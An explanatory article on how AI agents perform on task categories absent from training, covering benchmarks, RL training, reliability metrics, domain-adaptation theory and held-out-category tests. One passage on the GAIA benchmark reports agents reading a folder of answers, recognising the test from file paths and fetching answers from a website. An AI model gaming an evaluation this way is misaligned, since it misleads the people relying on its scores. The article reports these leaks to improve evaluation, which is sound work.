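# How AI agents perform on kinds of task they were not trained on

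## Agents, task categories and reliability

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained policy (a rule for choosing actions), that works through a task in several steps. It issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command. Companies use agents to shop, answer customers, write software and look things up. Developers train an agent on a limited set of tasks, and users then give it others, such as tasks that involve a new type of product, an unfamiliar procedure or different tools. An agent that has learned to buy one type of goods may buy another nearly as well, but a new procedure or environment can eliminate most of the improvement from training.

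### One purchase, step by step

Many studies of agents use WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) stocked with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on how to prompt agents, includes a complete run. The agent's task is to buy a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. It types most of those words into the search bar. The first three results are a box of strawberry-banana crisps at $85, a variety pack of fruit snacks and some banana crisps. The agent writes a note on why the first two do not fit and opens the third, which comes in eleven flavours and three pack sizes. It clicks "apple cinnamon", then the pack of 16, then "Buy Now". The run ends with a score of 1.0, the maximum.

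The environment is the system in which the agent acts, simulated or real, including its tools, rules and test of success. Here that means the shop's pages, the search and click commands, and the scoring rule. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out the actions it writes. *State2State* (2026) includes a typical prompt template, made for a different environment, that gives the model the task, the recent history, the latest observation and a list of allowed actions at each step. The harness affects how well the agent performs. *ReAct* also shows the same model attempting the banana chips task with a prompt that left out the written notes. It opened the $85 crisps, bought them without choosing a flavour, and scored 0.125. Only the prompt differed between the two runs, although a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

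The base model is the model before the agent training under study, so which model counts as the base depends on the study. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Meta's Llama that almost never succeeded in WebShop. A short round of training there raised its success rate to 34.4%, and in one set of experiments they used this briefly trained model as the baseline for all later gains and losses.

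WebShop computes its score from the purchase alone. Behind each instruction lies a hidden list of the attributes and options that the shopper wants, plus a price limit:

score = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) ÷ (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

"Price met" is 1 or 0. A request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue at under $90 contains two attributes, one option and a price limit, so a purchase that is wrong only in colour earns 3/4. The type match lowers the score when the agent buys an obviously different kind of product. Researchers report the average score, usually out of 100, or the success rate, the share of attempts that pass the environment's test. In WebShop, only a perfect score passes. The two numbers can differ by several points. A recent training method, *Skill-V* (2026), reaches an average score of 92.5 and a success rate of 85.9%.

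An automatic test of this kind makes scoring errors. When Yao and colleagues rescored by hand a sample of purchases made by expert human shoppers, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9, because the automatic rule accepts only exact wording, not synonyms.

A task category, or task family, is a group of tasks that share a kind of goal, a procedure and a test of success. Buying banana chips and buying blackout shades belong to the same task category. In both, the agent searches, compares products, chooses options and buys, and the same formula scores the result. The two tasks differ in product category, which is the type of goods. Returning the banana chips to the same shop would belong to another task category, because the agent would have to find the order, check the returns policy and get the customer's confirmation, and the test would examine the order records. A category of either kind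 is known if the training under study included it and unseen if it did not. WebShop's original test barely covers unseen task or product categories. Yao and colleagues divided their 12,087 instructions between training and testing at random, and left a division by product category to future work.

### How developers train agents

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. The developer collects successful runs, splits them into pairs of a situation and the action that followed, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded action more probable in that situation. In 2022, Yao and colleagues did this with 1,012 human shopping runs, which yielded 1,421 examples of searches and 9,558 of clicks. The resulting agent succeeded 29.1% of the time, against 9.6% for a fixed rule that bought the first search result. The method has not changed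 much since. Its weakness is that the examples cover only situations the demonstrators encountered.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The environment gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Formally, the goal is to find the parameters θ that maximise the expected reward E[R(τ)], where τ is a whole attempt, from instruction to final action, by the model with those parameters. RL needs an environment that can score attempts, but no examples of correct runs. The choice of reward also matters. When Yao and colleagues added RL to their imitation-trained agent, its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate barely changed, from 29.1% to 28.7%. Its runs became half as long, and it matched more of the requested attributes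 but fewer of the requested options.

The usual form of RL for agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. A raw reward is hard to interpret because the same score may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. GRPO therefore has the model attempt the same task several times, often eight, and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward R receives the "advantage"

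A = (R − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation)

and every action in the attempt takes on that value. Suppose the two banana-chip runs had formed a group of two. The mean would be 0.5625 and the standard deviation 0.4375, so the good run would get +1 and the bad one −1. In a group of eight attempts at a pass-or-fail task, of which two pass, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Rare successes therefore pull hard. Older methods train a second network to predict how an attempt will turn out, and as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO saves memory by doing without one. The full formula also limits how far a single update can push the model, and it usually penalises drift away from a reference copy.

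If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason why SFT often comes first. Liu and colleagues found that their model's score stayed near zero in a simulated science laboratory even after extensive RL. They had to show it expert demonstrations before RL could work there. When the model succeeds occasionally, RL can greatly improve its performance in the training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WebShop result from 28.6 to 86.5 out of 100.

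### The environments that recur

Six environments supply much of the evidence on unseen categories.

- WebShop is the shop above, where the agent buys a product to match a written request. Its goods fall into five broad product categories: fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food.
- ALFWorld is a set of household chores in text, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, adapted from a visual simulator; the agent types commands such as "open fridge" and reads what happens. There are six types of chore: placing an object, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it.
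- SciWorld is the common short name for the laboratory world that Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, built around 30 tasks from elementary-school science. In one of them the agent wires a metal fork into a circuit with a battery and a bulb to find out whether the fork conducts.
- Sokoban is an old puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Liu and colleagues use a single box and give the model all positions as coordinates.
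- BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". Its commands include turning, moving forward, picking things up and going through doors.
- SearchQA poses factual questions, which the agent answers with the help of a search engine. It has only two commands, search and answer, and Xi and colleagues accept an answer only if it matches the reference exactly.

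Shridhar and colleagues call ALFWorld test chores "unseen" when they take place in rooms the agent has not met, but these chores belong to the same six types as those in training. In *Skill0.5*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained on three of the types (placing, cooling and cleaning) and kept the other three for testing. Heating an object was therefore an unseen task category, even though the kitchen and the commands were familiar.

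### Average success and reliability

A success rate is an average, and a customer may care more about whether the agent will get the same job right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this consistency in agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. It defines pass^k ("pass hat k") as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, pass^4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, and pass^8 is about 17%.

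An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent, pass@4 is 99.8%. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can run several candidate solutions against tests and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work in which every attempt takes effect, such as issuing refunds. Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and computing C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the fraction of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10.

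The 41% figure assumes that the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest also has an 80% success rate, but its pass^4 is 80% because all its failures fall on the same tasks. Real agents lie somewhere between these two cases. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. An agent can therefore be dependable in some categories and nearly useless in others, which a single pooled average does not show.

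In *New Paper*, a post about their study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that accuracy rose substantially but reliability only modestly across 14 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed it when they repeated it under identical conditions. The researchers' definition of reliability covers this consistency as well as robustness, calibration and the severity of failures. They concede that shortcomings in reliability might not matter once accuracy is high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

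### Why deployment reaches categories that training did not

Training covers few task categories mainly because environments are expensive. Reinforcement learning needs a simulator that can restart the same task many times and score each attempt. Liu and colleagues point out that these simulators are costly to build, that they may be infeasible for a company's private systems, and that most public ones cover particular websites or workflows. Records of real use are not a substitute, because they mostly hold one attempt per request, made by an earlier version of the model, whereas GRPO compares several attempts by the current one. A company can't collect several attempts from live requests either, because an action such as refunding a customer can't be repeated just to compare approaches.

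Agents in use are not limited to the kinds of task they were trained on. Xi and colleagues note that deployed agents often meet environments that require different background knowledge, present information differently and accept different commands. Zhu and colleagues describe how users also keep adding written instructions for new tasks to an agent's library after its training has ended. A retailer that starts using its shopping agent for returns or accounting creates, in a day, a category of task the agent has not seen, and the agent's record on purchases is weak evidence of how well it will do on the new tasks.

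## How a change of task category differs from a change of inputs

A shopping agent's record is weak evidence about returns because the record is an average, and an average covers only the work that went into it. Let p(c) be the share of the agent's tasks that belong to category c, and s(c) the success rate on those tasks. Then

average success = Σ p(c) × s(c)

with the sum running over every category the agent meets. The average can change for three different reasons:

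- The inputs within a category change. Customers word their requests differently, or the shop redesigns its pages, and s(c) rises or falls in the categories affected.
- The shares p(c) change. The agent gets more of its hard tasks and fewer of its easy ones, but handles each kind as well as before.
- A new category arrives. The sum gains a term, and nobody has measured its s(c).

### A worked example

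Suppose an agent handles four equally common task categories with success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for an average of 0.75. If a redesign of the shop's pages cuts the best rate from 0.9 to 0.7, the average falls to 0.70.

If the pages stay the same but the mix of work drifts towards the harder categories, so that the shares become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.24, which is again 0.70. However, only the effect of the drift was predictable. An operator who had kept separate records for the four categories and knew the new shares could have calculated the 0.70 in advance.

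Finally, suppose a fifth category makes up 40% of the work and the original four divide the other 60% equally. If the agent succeeds on 30% of the new tasks, the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.57. Even if the operator had known the 40% share in advance, any amount of old data would have shown only that the average would be between 0.45, if the agent always failed on the new tasks, and 0.85, if it never did.

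The boundaries between task categories are partly a matter of choice. Each s(c) is an average over the inputs in category c, so an analyst who divided the categories finely enough could describe many changes of inputs as changes in the categories' shares. It is sensible to stop dividing at the level of the task category because the tasks in it have the same procedure and the same test of success, so good results on some of them are a reason to expect success on the rest.

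### Covariate shift and reweighting

In the simpler case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email and then applies to a new user. The new user receives different messages but mostly agrees with current users about what counts as spam.

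The standard correction is to reweight the old data. Each old example x gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new work) ÷ (frequency of x in the old work)

so that the old data, once weighted, have the same mix as the new work. In the example above, the four categories get weights of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the weighted average of the old results is the correct 0.70. A developer can use the same weights in training, which makes mistakes on the newly common tasks cost more.

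The weight for the fifth category would be 0.4 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no old examples to apply it to. A category that was rare in the old work causes a milder version of this problem. If it made up 0.1% of the old work and now makes up 40%, each old example of it gets a weight of 400. A log of 1,000 tasks would contain about one such example, and the forecast for 40% of the future work would depend on whether that single run succeeded.

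A new task category can fit the definition of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The right action on a sneaker's product page depends on whether the customer wants to buy the sneakers or return them, but the agent's input includes the customer's request as well as the page. The right answer for that request and page together is the same as before, although the agent never saw the combination in training. The correction for covariate shift can still fail, because it also needs the old and new inputs to overlap.

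### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

How much can success fall when a model moves to inputs it was not trained on? Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit for a simple setting, in which a model sorts inputs into two classes. They call the old setting the source (S) and the new one the target (T), and each consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right labels. H is the family of classifiers that the training method can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

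ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m] + λ

The left side is the error rate on the target, which is what the developer wants to know. The right side has four terms.

- ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source. Ordinary training reduces it, and ordinary testing measures it.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.
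- The square-root term covers the error from estimating the divergence on a sample of m unlabelled inputs from each side. The letter v stands for the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the family is: the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.
- λ is the combined error, on source and target together, of the single classifier in H that does best on the two.

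The divergence term matters most here. When it is large, there are pairs of classifiers that agree on everything in the training data but disagree on the new inputs, and the training data can't show which of them is right. The paper also gives a practical way to estimate a simpler version of the divergence, which is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets of inputs are.

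The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. The error of h on the target is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

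λ is small when one classifier can serve both settings. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) interprets it as the mismatch between the two labelling rules, which is zero if the rules are identical and H contains them. When λ is large, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, no classifier does well on both sides, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good one for the target. Making the two sets of inputs look more alike may not help then either, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). Nor can a developer measure λ without labelled examples from the target, which are exactly what is missing when a category is new.

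The bound is loose in the worked example. If each task is a single classification with a source error of 0.25, and some pair of classifiers agrees on all the old tasks and disagrees on all those in the new category, then half the divergence is 0.4. The bound then allows an error as high as 0.65 plus λ, even ignoring the sampling term. The success rate it guarantees is therefore at most 0.35, which is worse than the floor of 0.45 from simple arithmetic. If the new category made up all the work, half the divergence would be 1 and the bound would rule nothing out, since no error rate can exceed 1. The sampling term is also large in practice. For a family with a VC dimension of just 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.57 with 10,000 examples from each side and still 0.07 with a million. Neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, which make the term larger.

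When the divergence is low, a classifier that does well on the source "might" do well on the target, as *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) puts it. When the divergence is high, the theory doesn't guarantee that the classifier will do well or that it will do badly. For agents built on large language models, λ is probably small in most cases, because one such model can learn both to buy and to return goods if its training covers both. The guarantee is lost because of the divergence. Labelled examples from the target restore it. Ben-David and colleagues show that the distance between the two settings matters less as training puts more weight on these examples.

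A model can still succeed when divergence is high, depending on what it happened to learn beyond its examples. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, show this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from a list of examples, and drew the training rules from a limited region. A statistician who knew that region and reasoned perfectly would never guess a rule outside it, so for an outside rule, their best possible guess would be the nearest rule inside. Once the training rules were varied enough, the transformers did better than this on outside rules, because they had failed to learn the ideal solution for the training region.

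### What can change in an agent's task

A spam filter receives one input and gives one answer, but an agent has a request, tools, the tools' results, and a goal, and any of these can change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) define OpenAgent, a problem setting in which a tool-using agent faces four types of shift.

- In a query shift, the request changes. The customer may word a familiar request in an unfamiliar way, or want something different.
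- In an action shift, the tools change. A tool may get a new name and keep its function, or keep its name and behave differently. A developer may also merge tools, split them, or reverse the order in which they depend on one another.
- In an observation shift, the results change. The agent may get a table where it used to get structured data, or an error message, or nothing at all. It then has to distinguish an error that it can work around from one that makes the task impossible.
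- In a domain shift, the request, tools and results all change together, but the underlying plan stays the same. Lv and colleagues move an agent from looking up addresses to registering medical patients. Both jobs follow a chain of searching, selecting and confirming.

This division does not line up with the one between inputs and categories. A query shift can be a reworded purchase request, which is an input-level shift, or a request for a refund, which is a new task category. A domain shift changes the most on the surface, but it is easier for the agent than many new categories because the agent can reuse a plan it already knows. It may not be able to do that when it moves from purchases to returns, because some steps of a return have no counterpart in a purchase.

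Lv and colleagues also explain why a shift can hurt an agent more than a classifier. When a spam filter misjudges one message, the mistake doesn't affect how it judges the next. An agent, however, chooses each action based on its whole history, which consists of the request, its earlier actions and their results. One mistake changes the next result, which enters the history and influences every later choice. Suppose an agent that has only learned to buy is asked to return some sneakers. It searches the catalogue for them, and the shop displays an ordinary page of results. The history now looks like the start of a purchase, so the agent is likely to continue as it did in training and may end up buying a second pair.

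A small drop in accuracy per step can greatly reduce the share of long tasks an agent completes. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one error ruins the task, it completes 82% of ten-step tasks and 36% of fifty-step tasks. If a shift lowers the rate per step to 95%, those figures fall to 60% and 8%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from them. An early error tends to make later ones more likely, because it leads the agent into situations that its training did not cover. But an agent, unlike a classifier, can go back and correct an error it notices.

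### Locating the change

For agents trained with RL, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal division. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the true state of the environment, o is what the agent observes, a is its action, s′ is the state that follows, and r is the reward. Each factor is a place where a shift can originate, and each has a counterpart in an online shop:

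- The initial state, p(s), changes if the agent finds items already in the basket when it starts.
- The observation mechanism, p(o | s), changes if the shop displays the same products on redesigned pages.
- The policy's implementation, p(a | s, o), changes if the operator runs a compressed copy of the model to save money. Further learning does not count as a shift of this type.
- The transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), change if "Buy Now" opens a confirmation page where it used to complete the order.
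- The reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′), changes if the same purchase now earns a different score.

A new task category nearly always changes the reward, because it has its own test of success, and it often also changes the starting state and the dynamics. A change of inputs alone does not change the reward rule. The two schemes complement each other, because Lv and colleagues have no separate heading for the test of success and Wibowo and colleagues have none for the written request.

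Wibowo and colleagues distinguish the source of a shift from its timing and its visible effects. The change may come between training and deployment, while the agent is working, or both. Variety in the data is not by itself a shift. For example, obstacles that always move one square per step constantly produce new scenes under the same rule, but the dynamics change if the obstacles start to move at random.

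Conversely, a real shift may not show in what the agent sees. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods. An operator who monitored only the camera's pictures would notice nothing until the agent moved and the picture moved the wrong way.

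Wibowo and colleagues conclude that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness to others. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments they review, no single method performs best under every shift. Each study they selected tests changes in only some of the five components, and none tests a change in the observation mechanism or in the policy's implementation.

### From a new product type to a new environment

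The cases that an agent's operator is likely to meet can be put in order by how much of the task changes.

| Case | Request | Tools | Results and dynamics | Goal and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product type: from fashion to furniture in WebShop | New | Same | New product data, same pages | Same |
| New task type in a familiar environment: from cooling to heating in ALFWorld | New | Same | Mostly the same | New goal, similar procedure |
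| New procedure in the same business: from purchases to returns | New | Partly new | Partly new | New |
| New environment: from WebShop to ScienceWorld | New | New | New | New |

A new product type counts as an input-level shift, because the task category stays the same. An agent trained only on fashion has no examples of either sofas or refunds, so reweighting its training examples fails for both. Sofas are still the more hopeful case, because the procedure carries over. By contrast, an agent that moves from shop tasks to laboratory tasks keeps little except its general ability to read, plan and follow instructions, much of which it had before its agent training.

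The order is a reasonable first guess at how much less often an agent will succeed, but it is based only on how many parts change. Changing a single part can make the agent fail if it relied on that part.

### Reworded, moved and changed tasks for robot arms

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a robotics benchmark that applies both levels of shift to the same trained policy. It modifies LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and placing it in a basket. Many policies score above 90% on LIBERO, but the paper points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. The LIBERO-PRO variants change one aspect at a time. The paper represents a task as an instruction, an environment and a success test, and only the "task" variant changes the success test.

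In *E0.5*, Lai, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a new robot policy on these variants. The policy is built on a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, and it succeeded in 98.90% of standard LIBERO trials. They then ran 2,000 trials for each kind of change without training the policy further, and listed results for six other policies.

| What changes | Level of the shift | Success of E0.5 | Range across all seven policies |
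|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Input | 94.35% | 82.90–97.25% |
| Objects | Input | 83.45% | 73.00–95.90% |
| Background and lighting | Input | 53.80% | 31.70–53.80% |
| Positions of objects | Input | 23.05% | 0.05–23.05% |
| Task | Category | 22.15% | 1.10–22.15% |

E0.5's success rate fell by more than three quarters when the task changed, although these changes are fairly mild. The robot stays at the same kind of table and uses the same movements, and Zhou and colleagues describe the variant as changing the target object or the action. Some of the changes are therefore closer to a new product type than to a new procedure. A policy can fail even when the new task only combines tasks it already knows. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

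A policy that ignores its instructions would also score well when they are reworded. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still put the dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, it grasped the soup, and when they took the bottle away, it grasped at the air. They tested earlier policies, so E0.5 may follow its instructions more closely, but its score of 94.35% for reworded instructions doesn't show that on its own. It is also unclear what the score for changed objects measures, because Lai and colleagues describe this variant as substituting objects, whereas Zhou and colleagues define it as altering their colour, texture and size.

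Moving the objects lowered success rates about as much as changing the task did. The gap between 23.05% and 22.15% could be due to chance over 2,000 trials, and four of the seven policies did clearly worse with moved objects than with a changed task. By the definitions above, moving the objects is only an input-level shift, since the goal, the commands and the success test stay the same. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised movements, with the arm reaching for where the object stood in training. Two of the policies they tested failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and a stronger one kept working until about 0.4.

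Their follow-up benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), is more cautious about the cause, accepting that such behaviour doesn't by itself prove memorisation. But it confirms that changes to inputs can severely reduce performance. It tests 17 policies on 42 kinds of change, none of which alters the goal or the success test. Changes made before the robot started lowered success rates by an average of 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the policy, and changes made while it was working lowered them by 17 to 33. Rewording was again among the mildest changes. The harshest altered how the robot's actions were carried out, and it left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less on tasks whose goals they had all practised.

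## Measuring the loss on unseen categories

LIBERO-PRO keeps a robot policy's training the same and alters the tasks afterwards. Researchers who test language-model agents usually keep the collection of tasks fixed and leave whole categories out of the training. They then compare the agent's results on the categories it trained on with its results on the others.

### The held-out-category test

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) includes a small test of this kind in ALFWorld. The procedure below is based on that test, with a few added precautions.

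1. Define the categories. The study used ALFWorld's six types of chore.
2. Withhold whole categories. Cooling an object and placing two objects stayed out of the training. The tester also sets aside some tasks of the known types, so that the agent faces fresh tasks in both halves of the test.
3. Train the agent on the rest. The study used RL to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on placing, examining, cleaning and heating.
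4. Test both the agent and its base model on both groups, with the same harness. If the tester runs each task several times, the results also give pass^k for each category.
5. Repeat with other splits. There are fifteen ways to withhold two types out of six, and the study tried one.

| Type of chore | Group | Before training | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | Known | 91.9% | 95.5% | 3.6 |
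| Examine under a lamp | Known | 52.9% | 83.0% | 30.1 |
| Clean and place | Known | 48.4% | 67.9% | 19.5 |
| Heat and place | Known | 44.8% | 86.6% | 41.8 |
| Cool and place | Unseen | 42.8% | 58.1% | 15.3 |
| Place two objects | Unseen | 21.2% | 36.0% | 14.8 |

The last step matters because the known types gained between 4 and 42 points, so withholding different types could have produced quite a different result. *TokenCast* (2026) withholds each of ten areas of work in turn and trains on the other nine, although it forecasts how much text an agent will process, not whether the agent succeeds. It also gives the forecaster a few tasks from the withheld area and compares it with one trained on those tasks alone, which shows whether the other nine areas contributed anything. Liu and colleagues instead trained in one environment at a time and tested in the other three. They ran every experiment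 three times with different random seeds and averaged the last four saved versions of each model, so that the result would not depend on one lucky run or a favourable choice of version.

### Leaks and arbitrary labels

The test is invalid if the agent has already encountered the withheld categories. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the official ScienceWorld test, like ALFWorld's, draws its tasks from the same groups as the training tasks. Earlier training can also expose the agent to the withheld categories, though this is less visible. One of the starting models that Liu and colleagues used had already been trained on recorded runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, so those environments were unseen only in the sense that the later RL didn't include them.

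Developers can also cause a leak by using results on the withheld categories to choose the prompt or decide when to stop training, because those categories then help shape the agent. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying how classifiers and similar models perform on changed data, avoids this by using two unfamiliar sets, one for tuning models and the other for reporting results. Repeated runs of a task must also all stay on the same side of the split, as they do in TokenCast.

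Agents can sometimes find a test's answers in their environment. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, running code and reading files. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks in the harness that its researchers had used for GAIA. The agent could open a folder that contained the correct answers. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. And in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy of the answers. The researchers have since fixed all three leaks.

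Category labels can also distort the measured loss. A tester who treats shoes and boots as two task categories will find almost no loss, because the two are nearly the same task. Broad labels can mislead too. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, sorts its tasks into six categories and divides each of those into subcategories and templates. The six categories accounted for a median of 5.7% of the variance in scores, while subcategories and templates together accounted for 37.5%, so the broad label is a weak predictor of whether an agent can do a task. If a tester withheld one of the six and saw no loss, that might be because the other five include tasks with the same demands. It would be more informative to withhold a subcategory first, then the whole category above it, and see whether the loss grows.

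### Four ways to state the loss

Let K and U be the agent's average success rates on known and unseen categories, and K₀ and U₀ the base model's success rates on the same tasks. Then

raw gap = K − U

change from base = U − U₀

retained gain = (U − U₀) ÷ (K − K₀)

With each type of chore weighted equally, the ALFWorld experiment above gives K = 83.3%, U = 47.1%, K₀ = 59.5% and U₀ = 32.0%.

The raw gap is therefore 36.2 points, but it doesn't measure only the effect of unfamiliarity, because the model already had a gap of 27.5 points before it was trained on any of the chores. The study also trained an agent to learn across repeated attempts at a task. Its gap was 28.8 points, close to the untrained model's, because it gained almost as much on the unseen chores as on the known ones. The raw gap also doesn't show how good an agent is, since an agent that succeeds on 10% of both known and unseen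 chores has no gap.

The agent improved by 15.1 points over the base model on chores it had never practised. This change from base shows whether training helped or harmed, but it doesn't show how much the agent improved on the categories it was trained on, and it depends on which model is used as the base.

The retained gain is the gain on unseen categories divided by the gain on known ones, here 15.1 ÷ 23.8, or 63%. It is the best single measure of how much of the training carried over, but it is unreliable when training achieves little on the known categories, because the denominator is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Tasks that were already easy before training also distort it. The untrained model succeeded on 91.9% of simple placing chores, so training could add at most 8.1 points there. Without that type, the average gain on known chores would be 30.5 points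 and the retained gain would fall to 49%.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the changes are. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, RL in ALFWorld raised the success rate there by 60.6 points and lowered it in the other three environments by an average of 6.7. RL in ScienceWorld raised the success rate there by 20.2 points and lowered it elsewhere by 2.2. The retained gain is −11% in both cases, although the first agent lost about three times as many points in the other environments.

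Liu and colleagues compared their agents by rank. For each environment, they ranked the agents trained elsewhere, then added up each agent's ranks, so a lower total is better. The ScienceWorld agent scored 3, the best possible total over three unseen environments, and the ALFWorld agent scored 8, the worst of the four. Ranks are useful for combining environments in which success rates mean different things, but they leave out the size of the differences and the comparison with the base model. All twelve transfers in these experiments were losses relative to the base model, and the ScienceWorld agent ranked best because it lost the least.

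All four measures can also hide a category in which the agent fails completely. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, proposes reporting the standard deviation across categories as well, but notes that this is the same for an agent that scores 10% in every category as for one that scores 85% in every category. A table of every category before and after training, like the one above, is short and lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

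### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

An agent may score lower on the withheld categories simply because they are harder. WILDS gives the example of a model that learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the American fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and the model would score lower there even if it had trained only on American photographs. The gap between its European and American scores would then combine the effect of harder photographs with the effect of training on a different region.

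Some tests deliberately combine unfamiliarity with difficulty. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* replaces the official ALFWorld and ScienceWorld splits with a stricter one, in which the agent trains on the easy groups of tasks and is tested on the hard groups. That may be a realistic challenge, but the resulting gap can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

The base model's results are only a partial measure of difficulty, because categories with similar starting scores can differ greatly in how much there is to gain from training. In the ALFWorld experiment, the untrained model scored 44.8% on heating and 42.8% on cooling. RL then raised heating, which was in the training set, by 42 points and cooling, which was not, by only 15. The difference between these gains is not a clean estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity, since cleaning, which the agent had also practised, started at 48.4%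 and gained only 20 points.

A better control is a comparison agent, trained in the same way except that its training includes the withheld category. If C is its success rate on that category, the raw gap splits in two:

K − U = (K − C) + (C − U)

Part of the loss is due to difficulty, because it remains even when the agent has practised the category. The rest is due to unfamiliarity. WILDS separates the two for the wheat photographs by comparing two models. The model trained without American fields scored 49.6% on them, and one trained on a mixture that included them scored 63.3% on the same kind of test, so about 14 points were due to unfamiliarity. Both models should train on the same total amount of data, or the second will have an unfair advantage. Even then, the comparison may slightly understate the loss, because the second model has to learn both kinds of field at once.

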